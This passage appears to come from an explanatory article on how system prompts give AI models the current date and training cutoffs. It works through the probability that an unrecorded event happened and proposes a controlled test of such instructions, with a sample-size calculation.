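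With fewer documents about the months in that gap, a model can infer less from having no record of an event. Suppose that an agency had a 0.5 chance of issuing a rule. If it did, the chance that the model learned about it is 0.95 for a well-covered month, 0.4 for a thinly covered one and zero after the training data ends. If the agency didn't issue the rule, assume that the model certainly has no record of one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rule exists even though the model has no record of it is

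0.5 × P(no record if issued) ÷ (0.5 × P(no record if issued) + 0.5)

| When the rule was due | P(no record if issued) | Chance that the rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reliable cutoff | 0.05 | 5% |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.6 | 38% |
| After the training data ends | 1 | 50% |

A model can reasonably doubt that the rule exists in the first case, but not in the other two. If a prompt gave only the later cutoff, the model might assume a thinly covered month was well covered and deny a real event. Stating the reliable cutoff avoids this.

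Giving the earlier date also has a drawback, because the model may withhold what it knows. NIST selected the HQC encryption method in March 2025, between Haiku 4.5's two cutoffs, so the model may have learned about it, but its prompt tells it to neither agree with nor deny claims about anything after January. A model could do better with both dates. A second Haiku 3.5 prompt, for chats with text and images, takes a similar approach by telling the model to answer questions about events shortly before its cutoff but to warn that its information may be limited.

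A stated cutoff can also be wrong. That second prompt puts Haiku 3.5's cutoff at the start of December 2024, while the text-only prompt puts it in July. Both are dated 22 October 2024, although the second mentions a Claude model from February 2025. Unless Anthropic had retrained Haiku 3.5, at least one of the cutoffs was wrong. Stating a cutoff that is too late could be harmful, since GPT-4o went from denying a meeting to confidently reporting it when researchers moved its stated cutoff by a month.

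Two different cutoffs stated in one chat can also both be correct, because users can switch models partway through a conversation. Anthropic therefore tells its models that earlier messages stating a different cutoff may be accurate.

### Applications that leave out the date

Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own software. A company that makes a tenancy-law assistant, for example, has to supply the date, the cutoff and any notices itself. If it sends only the tenant's question, the model has to guess how old its information is. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also does not publish prompts for two of its own products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

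OpenAI and Google also publish their models' cutoffs, but a published cutoff affects a conversation only if someone puts it in the prompt. The software for Meta's Llama 3 models adds a date and a cutoff automatically, which protects developers who forget to include them, as long as the date is correct.

Adding the date takes little work. Software should fill it in for each conversation, because a fixed date would soon mislead the model. In Fable 5.1's prompt, the date appears only once, near the end. Willison notes that this suits caching, in which a system saves its work on the unchanged opening of a prompt and reuses it. If the date were at the top, the system would have to reprocess everything after it whenever the date changed.

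The instructions can also lose their effect in a long chat. According to the October 2025 prompts, "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations," and Anthropic may add reminders to the user's messages. An application that supplies the date only at the start may need similar reminders.

### Measuring the effect of the instructions

Anthropic's prompt pages don't include measurements of how these instructions change answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues and Zahran and colleagues varied the stated date, and the GPT-4o test varied the stated cutoff. None of the three tested a model on a large set of post-cutoff questions both with and without instructions like Anthropic's.

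Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 5 wouldn't isolate the effect of the suspension notice either, because the models differ in much more than their prompts. A proper test would use one model and eight prompts, covering every combination of including or omitting the date, the cutoff, and the instruction to flag old information. Researchers could ask the model the same questions with each prompt and count abstentions, persistence answers, denials, and flagged and unflagged projections.

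The size of the test matters. Suppose that 200 separate questions per prompt showed unflagged false answers falling from 30% to 20%. The standard error of that difference, a measure of its random variation, would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.043

The fall of 0.10 would be a little over twice the standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Ten or twenty questions would be too few to distinguish a fall of this size from chance.

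The questions should include false reports from users as well as real changes, or a prompt that made the model agree with every report would appear to work. Researchers would also need to test notices separately, asking about events a notice describes and later developments it leaves out, because a model might repeat the supplied facts perfectly and still invent what happened next.
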